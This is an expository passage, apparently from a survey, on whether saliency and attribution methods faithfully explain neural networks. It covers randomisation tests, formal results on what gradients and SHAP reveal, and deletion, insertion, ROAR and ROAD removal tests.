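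A network's architecture can also produce a recognisable picture. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* analyses a network that slides a single 3 by 3 filter over the image, then applies ReLU and sums the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding ReLUs are active. That pattern is the same throughout an evenly coloured area, so the gradient is constant there and changes at edges. The map therefore shows outlines even when the filter is untrained, and a person who sees the outline of a bird tends to conclude that the network recognised the bird. The paper also compares saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that uses no model, and finds some of them strikingly similar.

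No method comes out well in every study. The table leaves a cell blank where the study didn't report that method.

| Method | Same map after a shift of the input (Kindermans and colleagues) | Resists manipulated images (Dombrowski and colleagues) | Changes with random weights (Adebayo and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | yes | no | yes |
| Guided backpropagation | yes | no | no |
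| Gradient × input | no | no | in sign, less in appearance |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | no | no | in sign, less in appearance |
| LRP | no | no | |
| Grad-CAM | | | yes |

### The dispute over the tests

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), by Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld, argues that the results of these checks depend on the task. Most ImageNet photographs show one object. A trained network should respond to that object, but an untrained one may too, because the object contains the edges and contrasts, so similar maps for the two networks could both be right.

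To separate the two explanations, Yona and Greenfeld put several objects in one image, such as a digit and a geometric shape. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape, so a good map should highlight the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both did this, and their maps looked clearly different from those of a random network. The test therefore gives no reason to prefer either method on these tasks.

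This refutes the strongest reading of the 2018 results, that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. But for a photograph of a single object, a user still can't tell from the map whether the network has learned anything.

Alexander Binder and colleagues criticised the cascading version of the test in 2023. Randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact, so units there that responded strongly still do. Suppose the last layer computes a weighted sum of two units, with activations 10 and 0.1, and its weights are drawn at random from the same bell curve. The second unit contributes more only if its weight is over 100 times larger, which happens 0.6% of the time. A correct map of contributions should therefore rank the first unit on top before randomisation and, 99.4% of the time, afterwards. The slopes are the weights, so either unit is equally likely to have the larger slope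 after randomisation. The test thus favours methods that report slopes over methods that report contributions, even if both are right.

They also object that if lower similarity counts as better, a method that returns new random numbers each time gets a perfect score. Gradient maps of deep networks are noisy, which may explain part of the maps' good scores.

Anna Hedström and colleagues responded in 2024 with two revised tests. One averages the maps over many noisy copies of the input before comparing them, so that noise in a map is not mistaken for sensitivity to the weights. The other randomises the whole network at once, which also avoids the problem with cascading, and checks whether the map's entropy, a measure of disorder, increases, instead of comparing maps directly. This second test assumes that a correct map is simpler for a trained network than for a random one, which is plausible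 for photographs of single objects but not guaranteed.

Applied work still uses the original test. Saini and Manikandan (2026), in *FedXCrop*, trained a network to recognise crop diseases from photographs of leaves, and it classified 99.4% of test images correctly. They then randomised it from the top down and computed the average rank correlation with the original maps over 40 images of apple leaves:

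| Randomised so far | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| And the last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| And the next four blocks | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

The researchers conclude that SmoothGrad partly fails and that much of its map reflects the structure of the image. They therefore discount their own finding that SmoothGrad's highest-scoring pixel fell on diseased tissue about twice as often as Grad-CAM's. Spots on a leaf have strong contrast, so a method that follows contrast would find them anyway.

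The caution makes sense, but the test is weaker evidence for it than the table suggests. SmoothGrad's high figures come from the stages at which most of the network still has its trained weights, which is where Binder's objection applies. When the whole network is random, the two methods' figures are close. Neither method's maps contain negative scores, so the test can't detect changes of sign. The sample is also small, with 40 images of one kind of plant.

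### The dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 brain-imaging study. The researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran the standard analysis, which found brain regions that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. They had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some seemed active by chance.

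The paper collects similar results for neural networks. Saliency maps are one of several methods that have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The paper's own demonstration uses an untrained BERT model and 300 film reviews. Many of the model's internal activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on those activations predicted this better than chance.

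Some researchers propose using a randomised network as a null hypothesis when testing a saliency method. Suppose a method places 70% of its scores on the object for the trained network. If it places between 65% and 75% there for a hundred random networks, the 70% does not show that the map reflects anything the network learned. This comparison gives a number and a margin of error, where earlier checks relied on judging whether two pictures look alike. Researchers could also compare the trained network with a partly trained one, which would show what the later training added.

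They call passing such a comparison "a low bar" because several incompatible explanations can fit the same behaviour equally well, which they consider the deeper problem. They cite the manipulated images of Dombrowski and colleagues as an example. They argue that if the questions a map is meant to answer determined the map, a change that preserved the answers would also preserve the map.

An image can be manipulated so that its saliency map changes but the model's prediction does not. The manipulation also changes how the output responds to tiny changes in the pixels, and the plain gradient measures this correctly. However, such cases are a valid objection to treating the gradient as the reason for the prediction, since the supposed reason has changed and the prediction is the same.

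### What a pass is worth

A method has to pass a randomisation test if the user wants to know something that training has changed. If the map is the same for a trained and a random network, it can't help the user tell them apart or find a fault in the trained one. Given Yona and Greenfeld's objection, this applies only to images for which the two networks should get different maps.

Passing the randomisation test shows much less than failing it, because the rank correlation between two maps stays the same when both rankings are reversed. Reversing a method that passes, such as the plain gradient, gives the highest scores to the pixels with the smallest slopes. The reversed method has the same correlation at every stage of randomisation, so it also passes, even though it ranks the least influential pixels first.

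## What has been proved about gradient explanations

A randomisation test can show that a map depends on the model's weights, but not what a user may conclude from the map. Several groups have studied mathematically what someone can infer about a model's other outputs, given its output for one input and an explanation of that output. The answer depends mostly on what the person already knew about the model.

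### What an explanation rules out

We can describe that prior knowledge as a model class, the set of models that, as far as the person knows, could be the one explained. The class might contain all linear functions, or all decision trees with at most three tests on any path. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (since retitled *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*), Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) judge an explanation by its effect on this set.

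Call the class $\mathcal{F}$, the model $f$ and the input $x_0$. Knowing the output $f(x_0)$ rules out every model with a different output there. Knowing the explanation $E(f, x_0)$ then rules out every model that would have received a different explanation:

$$\mathcal{F}_{predict} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}$$

$$\mathcal{F}_{explain} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{predict} : E(g, x_0) = E(f, x_0)\}$$

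Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative only if the set of models consistent with it is less complex than the original set, because ruling out a few models tells us little. For example, decision trees with at most three tests per path have a gradient of zero at almost every input. A zero gradient at $x_0$ excludes only the trees that have a threshold exactly at $x_0$, so the tree could still do almost anything elsewhere.

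They measure complexity by how well a set of functions can fit random labels. Draw $n$ inputs from the data, toss a coin to give each one a label $\sigma_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$, find the function in the set that matches the labels best, and average the result over many draws:

$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E} \, \sup_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i \, g(x_i)$$

The Rademacher complexity $R_n(\mathcal{F})$ is 0 for a set $\mathcal{F}$ with only one function, because a fixed function matches random labels no better than chance. It is 1 for a set whose functions can reach $1$ or $-1$ at any points we choose. An explanation is informative if $R_n(\mathcal{F}_{explain})$ is smaller than $R_n(\mathcal{F}_{predict})$.

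The definition excludes some explanations that could pass a test of faithfulness. Suppose a lender explains an applicant's score by repeating the score. This explanation comes straight from the model and is never wrong, but the applicant can't use it to rule out anything new.

### Linear functions and all differentiable functions

For linear functions, no explanation can be more informative than the gradient. Suppose the possible functions are straight lines on the interval from 0 to 1, with slopes between $-1$ and 1, and the user knows the output at $x_0 = 0.5$. For one random point, the best-fitting line tilts as steeply as possible towards the label, so the complexity is the average distance of a random point from 0.5, which is 0.25. The gradient gives the slope, which leaves only one possible line and reduces the complexity to 0.

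The gradient of a linear model tells the user the model's weights, but not necessarily much about how the features relate to the target. *Explainable AI needs formalization* warns that this gradient can give a nonzero score to a feature that has no statistical association with the target. Suppose the target is a signal, one sensor $x_1$ reads the signal plus noise, and a second sensor $x_2$ reads only that noise. The model $x_1 - x_2$ recovers the signal exactly, and its gradient is $(1, -1)$. The model needs the second sensor to cancel the noise, even though that sensor's reading is unrelated to the signal.

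Günther and colleagues prove that when the class contains all differentiable functions with outputs between $-1$ and $1$, the gradient is not informative for any function in the class, at any input that isn't on the edge of the input space.

The proof changes a function only near $x_0$. Draw some random points and labels, and let $g$ be a function that fits the labels best among those with the right output at $x_0$. Its gradient at $x_0$ probably differs from that of $f$. With one input number, we can repair this by adding

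$$s\,(x - x_0)\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{x - x_0}{r}\right), \qquad s = f'(x_0) - g'(x_0)$$

where $\varphi$ is a smooth bump that equals 1 at zero and vanishes beyond a distance of 1. The added term is zero at $x_0$, has slope $s$ there, and vanishes at distances greater than $r$. The repaired function therefore has the same output and gradient as $f$ at $x_0$. The random points will not include $x_0$ itself, except with probability zero, so we can choose $r$ small enough to miss all of them. The repaired function then fits the labels exactly as well as $g$ did. Both complexities are 1, and the gradient has not reduced the set's ability to fit labels at all.

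So a user who knows only that the model is differentiable can learn the slope at $x_0$ from the gradient, but nothing about the output at any other input, however close. The manipulated images in the previous section relied on a similarly loose connection between gradient and output.

The added term is never larger than $|s|\,r$, so we can make it as small as we like. The result therefore also holds for differentiable functions that stay within some small distance of a straight line, such as $x + 0.01\sin(10000x)$ from the previous section. Knowing that a model is nearly linear narrows down its outputs a great deal, but also knowing the gradient doesn't narrow them down further. The gradient isn't informative for polynomials of unlimited degree either, though it becomes informative once the degree and the coefficients are bounded.

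Günther and colleagues concede that the gradient results may look "somewhat obvious" in hindsight, since a gradient depends on an arbitrarily small region. Their result that SHAP is not informative for decision trees of unlimited depth is more surprising, because SHAP averages the model's output over much of the input space. They expect the gradient results to carry over to SmoothGrad when the noise is small. Integrated Gradients may behave differently, because its path crosses a larger region.

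Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions, and the researchers find it hard to imagine that current methods of this kind could satisfy it. The theorem supports this view for an applicant who receives a gradient and no other information about the model. It is much less relevant to a developer who has the weights, because she already knows which function the model computes. Her model class therefore contains a single function, and no explanation can be informative in the theorem's sense. A saliency map may still help her notice something she couldn't have read off millions of weights, but Rademacher complexity doesn't measure that kind of help.

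### The same score for opposite behaviour

Bilodeau and colleagues consider a user with a specific question, such as whether raising a feature by a moderate amount raises the output. They treat the question as a hypothesis test. For changes of up to some size $\delta$, the null hypothesis is that the output rises with the feature, and the alternative is that it falls. The user sees only the attribution scores and applies a rule to them, such as concluding that the output rises if the score is positive.

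Two probabilities measure how well a rule performs. Specificity is the probability that the rule accepts the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when the alternative is true. Each is the worst case over all models that fit the relevant hypothesis. A perfect rule scores 1 on both. Guessing without using the map always gives scores that add up to 1. For example, tossing a coin gives 0.5 on both, and always rejecting the null hypothesis gives a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1.

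The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Completeness is the property described earlier, except that the baseline may be an average over several reference inputs. "Linear" has a slightly different meaning here from the one in the axioms for Integrated Gradients. If a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature must get the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. For all such methods, and for any rule,

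$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

so no way of reading the scores is guaranteed to beat guessing.

The one-feature function $f(x) = 0.6x^2 - x$ shows why. At $x = 1$, with a baseline of 0, completeness requires the only feature's score to be $f(1) - f(0) = -0.4$. The slope there is $1.2 - 1 = 0.2$, so raising $x$ to 1.1 raises the output from $-0.4$ to $-0.374$, even though the score is negative.

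The function $g(x) = -0.4x$ also has a score of $-0.4$, but raising $x$ to 1.1 lowers its output to $-0.44$. A rule that uses only the score must answer "falls" with the same probability $q$ for both functions. It is then right about $f$ with probability $1 - q$ and about $g$ with probability $q$. These probabilities add up to 1, and the rule's worst cases over all models can't be better than these two.

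To complete the proof, Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for any behaviour the user might ask about. We can keep $f$ unchanged between 0.9 and 1.1 and bend it elsewhere. To get a score of $+5$, for instance, we set the function to $-5.4$ at the baseline and draw a straight line from there up to $f(0.9) = -0.414$. Any score can therefore occur with any behaviour near the input. The theorem requires that the baseline can fall outside the range in question and that the model class includes functions with such bends, a condition that reasonably large ReLU networks meet. Han and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem guarantees a failure in some neighbourhood, whereas here the failure occurs in the neighbourhood the user asked about.

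Integrated Gradients has made no error in this example, because its score is a contribution measured from the baseline and not a slope.

The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, given a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and small enough changes to the input, a rule based on the gradient can separate models whose output changes by at most $\delta\varepsilon/2$ from models whose output changes by more than $\delta\varepsilon$, with specificity and sensitivity both equal to 1. Integrated Gradients and SHAP can fail at the same task however small the changes to the input are, because their scores depend on what the model does at a distant baseline.

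How small $\delta$ must be depends on the function. A constant function and a function that is flat only at $x$ both have zero gradient there, but for any fixed $\delta$ the second can change by more than $\delta\varepsilon$. Bilodeau and colleagues use one $\delta$ for a whole class of models, so their result can hold only if the class limits how fast slopes change.

### Do trained networks behave like the worst case?

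A reasonable objection is that both theorems concern very large model classes, and a function constructed to defeat a rule may look nothing like the functions that training produces.

Bilodeau and colleagues partly answer this by studying an average case instead of a worst case. They take functions of the form $ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$ and draw $a$ from a standard normal distribution. For $n = 2$ and a baseline of 0, the score is $a - 1$ and the slope is $2a - 1$, so their signs disagree when $a$ lies between 0.5 and 1, which happens 15% of the time. If the baseline is instead an average over the two inputs $-0.8$ and $0.8$, the score is $0.36a - 1$, and the signs disagree 31% of the time. For averaged baselines like this one, they report a range of 25% to 50%. These functions are far simpler than a neural network.

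They also ran an experiment with networks trained on five tabular datasets (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location in *E. coli*, and abalone age) and three image datasets (handwritten digits, clothing, and the small photographs of CIFAR-10). For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and picked 20 test examples.

For each feature, the researchers tested whether the output is higher on average when the feature goes up than when it goes down, and whether the output varies more than it does in 80% of a set of comparison cases. To get the true answers, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction, over 20 evenly spaced values, and recorded the output. They then measured how well each method's scores predicted these answers, using 40 different cut-offs for the score.

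Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed close to guessing in almost every case. Integrated Gradients generally did worse with a baseline of zeros than with every feature at its minimum. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some tabular tasks and no better on others. On images, all the methods performed close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues conjecture that the tabular networks were simple enough for a local slope to remain a good guide over a tenth of the feature's range.

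For Integrated Gradients and SHAP, the objection mostly fails, because ordinary training didn't produce networks for which these scores reliably forecast the response to a moderate change. For the plain gradient, the objection is partly right. Differentiability alone gives no reason to expect the gradient to forecast this response, yet the gradients of some tabular networks were useful for doing so, though users couldn't have known beforehand on which tasks. *Regional Explanations* gives another reason not to attribute every failure to exotic functions. It shows that LIME and the exact values that SHAP estimates can assign importance to features that neither influence the output nor depend statistically on features that do, even when all the features are independent.

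The image results are harder to interpret, because each feature was a single pixel and each test covered a sample of only ten pixels. Moving one pixel by a tenth of its range usually has very little effect on an image classifier. When the researchers tried ranges below 1%, they ran into rounding problems, with outputs that didn't change at all. The scores may therefore have failed at ranking effects that were all close to zero. People read a saliency map by its regions, such as a watermark or a bird's beak, and errors in single pixels could average out over a region. The experiment didn't test whether the maps would have done better on regions.

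### Limiting the curvature

Günther and colleagues show that the gradient becomes informative again if the model class limits two things, the length of the gradient and the rate at which the gradient changes. Limiting only the length is not enough, because the slope could still swing from one permitted value to another within an arbitrarily short distance. Write $K$ for the limit on the rate of change:

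$$\|\nabla f(x) - \nabla f(y)\| \le K\,\|x - y\|$$

Being informative requires only that the complexity falls by some amount, however slight, so the theorem doesn't reveal how useful the gradient is. A standard bound from calculus does. After a distance $t$, the slope in the direction of travel has changed by at most $Kt$. Adding up these changes over a step $v$ of length $s$ gives

$$|f(x + v) - f(x) - \nabla f(x)\cdot v| \le \frac{K s^2}{2}$$

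Suppose the gradient at an input has length 3 and $K$ is 10. For steps in the direction of the gradient, the bound gives:

| Step | Predicted rise | Largest error | Guaranteed range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.0005 | 0.0295 to 0.0305 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.25 to 0.35 |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 to 3.6 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | −2 to 8 |

For a step of 0.1, the prediction is off by at most a sixth of the predicted rise. The bound guarantees that the output rises only for steps shorter than 0.6, which is twice the gradient's length divided by $K$, so it gives no such guarantee for a step of 1.

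The same limit, $K$, makes Bilodeau and colleagues' result on small changes precise. A range of $\delta = \varepsilon/(2K)$ is small enough, and the rule is to call the model sensitive to a feature if the slope is steeper than $3\varepsilon/4$. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $K = 10$, the gradient is enough to determine whether the model is sensitive to the feature for changes of up to 0.05.

These results require knowing $K$, the limit on how fast the gradient can change. A ReLU network has no finite $K$ unless it is linear, because its gradient jumps where its linear pieces meet. Replacing the ReLUs with softplus gives a finite $K$, but $K$ has to cover the most sharply curved spot anywhere in the input space, so the guarantee may be too weak to use. For example, $x + 0.01\sin(10000x)$ has a $K$ of one million. Its slope at zero is 101, but the bound guarantees that increasing $x$ from zero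 increases the output only for steps of up to about 0.0002. A developer could train a model to have a small $K$, but it might fit the data less well.

### Certifying an explanation over a neighbourhood

The developer can also keep the same model class and supply more information with each explanation. Günther and colleagues define a locally stable explanation as a gradient together with a radius $r$ and a rate $k$, such that the gradients at any two points within distance $r$ of the input differ by at most $k$ times the distance between those points. They prove that these explanations are informative for the class of all differentiable functions with a limit on the gradient's length, although the gradient alone is not informative for that class.

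With a gradient of length 3, a radius of 0.2 and a rate of 10, the bounds in the table are guaranteed only for steps up to 0.2. That may be enough for a loan applicant who can raise her income slightly, but not for an auditor who wants to know what happens when a watermark disappears from an X-ray.

The assurance covers infinitely many inputs, so computing the gradient at a few hundred neighbouring points doesn't establish it. The function could have a narrow wiggle between those points. The developer has to prove the assurance from the weights, and a recipient who doesn't have the weights must trust the developer or find a way to check.

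Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) study such checks in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*. In their framework, a local explanation consists of a region and a simple function that has to approximate the model there. An outside auditor, or a group of users, pools many decisions with their explanations and looks for inconsistencies. They prove upper and lower bounds on how many queries this takes. Catching out a provider can take many queries if its explanations cover only very small regions, because a decision can contradict somebody else's explanation only if it falls inside that explanation's region. For example, if the region covers one customer in a million, an auditor who has collected 10,000 customers' decisions has about a 1% chance of holding even one that could contradict the explanation.

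Requiring explanations to be stable can also prevent them from showing people how to change a decision. Suppose a lender approves applicants whose value of $x$ is at least 1 or at most $-1$, and an applicant can change $x$ by no more than 1.05. At $x = 0.1$ she can qualify only by raising $x$, and at $x = -0.1$ only by lowering it, so a helpful score would be positive at the first point and negative at the second. If the score varies continuously, it must be zero somewhere between them, and an applicant there gets no direction even though she could qualify. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023) prove that, in general, no attribution method can be stable and also always point towards a change that works. Their counterexamples include ones for Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. They suggest that an explanation could list several options, which here would mean telling an applicant at $x =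 0$ that she can move in either direction.

### Training the model to be explained

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that the problem starts with training. People usually want to know the effect of removing a word or changing it substantially, and a gradient predicts that effect only if the model is close to linear over the whole change. Ordinary training doesn't reward this linearity, and a user who receives a finished model may have no way to check for it.

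The team works at Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable language models, and it sets two conditions for a faithful attribution. The scores must predict the effect of a specified change within a stated tolerance, and the model must have met that kind of changed input during training. Its language model, Steerling-8B, learns to restore tokens that the training procedure has hidden at random behind a mask. A token's score is the logit of the output with the token in place minus the logit with a mask there instead:

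$$a_i = \ell_y(x) - \ell_y(x_{\setminus i})$$

Masks are common in the training data, so a text with one token missing isn't an unusual input for this model. The method measures the change the user asked about without using a gradient.

The scores measure the effect of removing one token at a time, so they can mislead about combinations of tokens. If two words in a prompt are each enough to produce the answer, masking either one changes little and both get scores near zero, even though masking both would change the answer.

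According to Madsen and colleagues, Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation for training. A further module, which traces outputs to human-readable concepts, takes up 4% of the parameters. These are the company's own figures, and the 10% gap reflects both the effect of interpretability on performance and the smaller amount of training computation. When the company compared models with and without the concept module, it found a small performance loss that didn't grow with scale. The larger obstacle for most users is that the approach has to shape the model during training. The paper allows for applying it when fine-tuning an existing model, but with weaker guarantees.

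Developers can also train networks to have better-behaved gradients. Günther and colleagues cite computer vision studies which found that when networks are trained to resist small input changes designed to fool them, their gradients are often easier for people to interpret. This fits their theorem, but an easily interpreted map is plausible and may still be unfaithful. They also mention networks trained so that the gradient's length never exceeds 1. These networks meet only one of the theorem's two conditions, because their gradients can still change direction abruptly.

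### Asking the model directly

A user who wants to know how the output responds to a change can make the change and run the model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove how well this works for detecting whether a model is sensitive to a feature. Suppose the output can change by at most $L$ per unit of the feature, and the user wants to detect a response of size $\varepsilon$ somewhere within a range $\delta$. She tries $n$ random values in that range and reports sensitivity if any of them produces a response larger than $\varepsilon$. She never raises a false alarm, so her specificity is 1, and her sensitivity is

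$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

This works because a model with a limited slope can't have a response confined to an arbitrarily narrow spike. With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, each run has a 40% chance of detecting the response, and five runs have a 92% chance. The method assumes a limit on the slope, but under the same assumption Integrated Gradients and SHAP still do no better than guessing in the worst case.

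The number of runs needed grows quickly with the number of features that can change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs give a sensitivity of over 90%. This is consistent with a chance of about one in 9,500 per run, which is the 40% chance multiplied by itself ten times. By the same arithmetic, twenty features would take around 200 million runs. Bilodeau and colleagues also show that no method that only runs the model can do much better in the worst case.

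These figures apply to finding any response to any combination of values. An auditor who wants to know what happens when a particular watermark is removed needs only two runs per X-ray, one with the watermark and one without it. She doesn't need the weights or a limit on the curvature. But she has to choose what to put in the watermark's place, and the answer can depend on that choice.

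## Tests that remove or replace parts of the input

Removal tests evaluate a saliency map by comparing the model's output with and without certain features. If the map ranks certain pixels highest, removing them should change the output more than removing others would. Researchers often measure faithfulness this way, and many claims that one attribution method is better than another are based on the results.

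### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test of one map has four steps:

1. Rank the features from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Replace the top-ranked feature with something uninformative, such as a black pixel, and record the model's output for the original class.
3. Replace the next feature as well, record the output again, and continue until no features are left.
4. Plot the output against the fraction of features removed and compute the area under the curve.

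A good ranking makes the output fall early, so a small area is better. An insertion test starts with every feature replaced and restores them in the same order, so the output should rise early and a large area is better. Vitali Petsiuk and colleagues introduced both tests in 2018 along with RISE, an attribution method that hides random parts of an image many times and scores each pixel by the average output when that pixel is visible.

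If $x_{(i)}$ is the input after $i$ steps and there are $d$ features, the area in either test is the average output over the steps:

$$A = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} f(x_{(i)})$$

For $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, with zero as the replacement, deleting $x_1$ first gives outputs of 1 and 0, so the area is 0.5. Deleting $x_2$ first gives 3 and 0, so the area is 1.5. The ranking that puts $x_1$ first correctly scores better because its area is smaller.

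The results of these tests depend only on the order of the scores. Scores of $(3, 1)$ and $(300, 1)$ get the same area, so the tests can't check completeness or whether a score has the right size.

Removing one pixel per step takes 50,176 steps for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Testers save time by removing pixels in blocks or running only some of the steps. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, prove a bound on the error from sampling steps at random. For outputs between 0 and 1, it implies that 185 random steps give an area within 0.1 of the exact one at least 95% of the time.

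### Features that can replace each other

The function $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$ returns the larger of its two inputs, so its output at $(1, 1)$ is 1. Setting either input to zero leaves the output at 1, and setting both to zero lowers it to 0. Removing one input at a time therefore gives each a score of zero. Steerling-8B's scores have the same problem when either of two words alone is enough to produce the answer.

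Deletion tests remove features cumulatively, so they do reach the point where both are gone. But redundancy still affects which ranking wins. Suppose we add a small independent feature, so that $f = \max(x_1, x_2) + 0.1x_3$ at $(1, 1, 1)$. Since $x_1$ and $x_2$ are interchangeable, only three rankings are really different:

| Ranking | Outputs during deletion | Deletion area (lower is better) | Outputs during insertion | Insertion area (higher is better) |
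|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_3, x_1, x_2$ | 1.0, 1.0, 0 | 0.67 | 0.1, 1.1, 1.1 | 0.77 |
| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 1.1, 0.1, 0 | 0.40 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.03 |
| $x_1, x_3, x_2$ | 1.1, 1.0, 0 | 0.70 | 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 | 1.07 |

Removing one feature at a time gives the ranking $x_3, x_1, x_2$, because only $x_3$ changes the output by itself. The ranking $x_1, x_2, x_3$ scores best on the deletion test because it removes both copies first. The ranking $x_1, x_3, x_2$ scores best on the insertion test, because once one copy is back the other adds nothing, but it has the worst deletion area of the three. The best ranking differs between the two tests even though the model is simple enough to read and nobody has made a mistake.

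Møller and colleagues state that the two areas always add up to 1 if both tests use the same replacement. This is true of their deletion formula, which removes the lowest-ranked features first, but not of the usual deletion test, which removes the highest-ranked first.

The conflict also appears with real networks. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies methods that search for a good ranking by running the model on many partly hidden images. The standard greedy search tries every remaining region at each step and adds the one that helps most. It can miss regions that matter only in combination, as in $x_1x_2$, where restoring either feature alone leaves the output at zero. The paper's alternative, TRACE, samples whole sets of regions, keeps the best sets and samples more like them. The greedy search then starts from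 the best set found.

On the paper's set of correctly classified images, starting from TRACE improved ResNet-101's insertion area from 0.841 to 0.848 but worsened its deletion area from 0.130 to 0.142. With a second network, insertion improved from 0.668 to 0.685 and deletion worsened from 0.046 to 0.072. One would expect this, because TRACE scored each set by the output it restored, which is what an insertion test measures.

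### Unfamiliar inputs

If we black out half the pixels in a photograph of a dog and the "dog" score collapses, the network may have lost the evidence it was using, or it may be reacting to large black regions, which no training image contained. Only the first would help us judge the map, and the test can't separate the two. A ranking could even get a good deletion score by finding the pixels whose removal most disrupts the network's output, rather than those it used as evidence.

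The choice of replacement affects the result too. Black does nothing to pixels that are already black, a blur preserves large shapes, and random noise adds edges that weren't there. In Han and colleagues' life-expectancy experiment, replacing features with zero favoured one group of methods and adding noise favoured another. Møller and colleagues found a milder effect on ConvNeXt, an image classifier. They subtracted the deletion area from the insertion area, so higher is better:

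| Replacement | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.429 | 0.266 | 0.138 |
| Zero | 0.466 | 0.267 | 0.191 |
| Blurred image | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.160 |

The methods rank in the same order in every row, but RISE's lead over Integrated Gradients shrinks from 0.128 with noise to 0.038 with blur. Because the comparison covers only three methods and one network, it is weak evidence that rankings stay the same when the replacement changes.

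Ra-NEM, the paper's own method, trains a second network to predict the ranking that does best on insertion and deletion, using all three replacements during training. It averaged 0.494 over four image networks, compared with 0.374 for Integrated Gradients and 0.294 for the plain gradient, but on VGG-16 it came fifth, 0.139 behind RISE. The high average is a real achievement if the measure is valid, but it can't validate the measure, because Ra-NEM was trained to do well on it.

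Møller and colleagues also measured how much of the image they had to replace, following each map's ranking, before the predicted class changed. For ResNet-50, this was 17% with Ra-NEM, 24% with RISE and 31% with Integrated Gradients. This measure also involves setting pixels to zero, so unfamiliar inputs could affect it in the same way.

### Retraining after removal

In 2019 Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") to deal with unfamiliar inputs. They used an attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image, replaced the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% with the average colour, and trained a new network from scratch on the altered images. Because the new network was trained on such images, if its accuracy drops, the missing pixels must have carried information that the remaining ones didn't.

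Removing pixels at random showed how much retraining matters. On ImageNet, networks trained on images with a randomly chosen 90% of pixels replaced still classified about 64% of similarly altered test images correctly, compared with about 77% with intact images. Most of the information needed to name the object was still there. When a network trained on intact images fails on the altered ones, much of the failure must therefore come from how they differ from its training images.

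Removing the pixels ranked highest by the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation or ordinary SmoothGrad reduced accuracy no more than removing random pixels. Two variants of SmoothGrad did clearly better than random removal. One squares the gradients before averaging them over the noisy copies of the input, and the other takes the variance of the gradients across those copies.

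The main objection to ROAR is that it tests a different model from the one the map explains. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in the data and the original model uses only $x_1$. A correct map ranks $x_1$ first. After we remove $x_1$ and retrain, the new model learns to use $x_2$ and does just as well, so ROAR gives the map no credit for ranking $x_1$ first. ROAR is a good test of which pixels contain information that isn't available elsewhere in the image. Someone auditing a model already in use wants to know which pixels that model relies on, and those can be different pixels.

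Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each of the five fractions, or 25 networks for one attribution method on one dataset.

### Filling the gaps

In 2022 Yao Rong and colleagues found another problem with removal tests: the shape of the removed area can reveal the class. If a map correctly marks a bird and we paint those pixels grey, the image now has a bird-shaped hole. A retrained network can learn to recognise the hole, so its accuracy stays high and the map scores poorly on ROAR even though it marked the right pixels.

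Rong and colleagues' test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), fills in the removed pixels. Each becomes a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. Since those neighbours may be missing too, the software solves for all the missing pixels together. If two missing pixels in a row lie between brightness values of 30 and 60, they become 40 and 50 before the noise is added, because each is then the average of the values on either side. The filled area is a smooth patch without a sharp outline, and the original network can process it without retraining. They report that this reduces computation by up to 99%.

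ROAD also ranked attribution methods more consistently than earlier tests, whose rankings could depend on whether the most important or the least important pixels were removed first. But two tests that agree can still share a bias. Few photographs contain smooth patches like the ones ROAD fills in, so the altered images are still unfamiliar to the model, though less so than in earlier tests.

### Testing the measures

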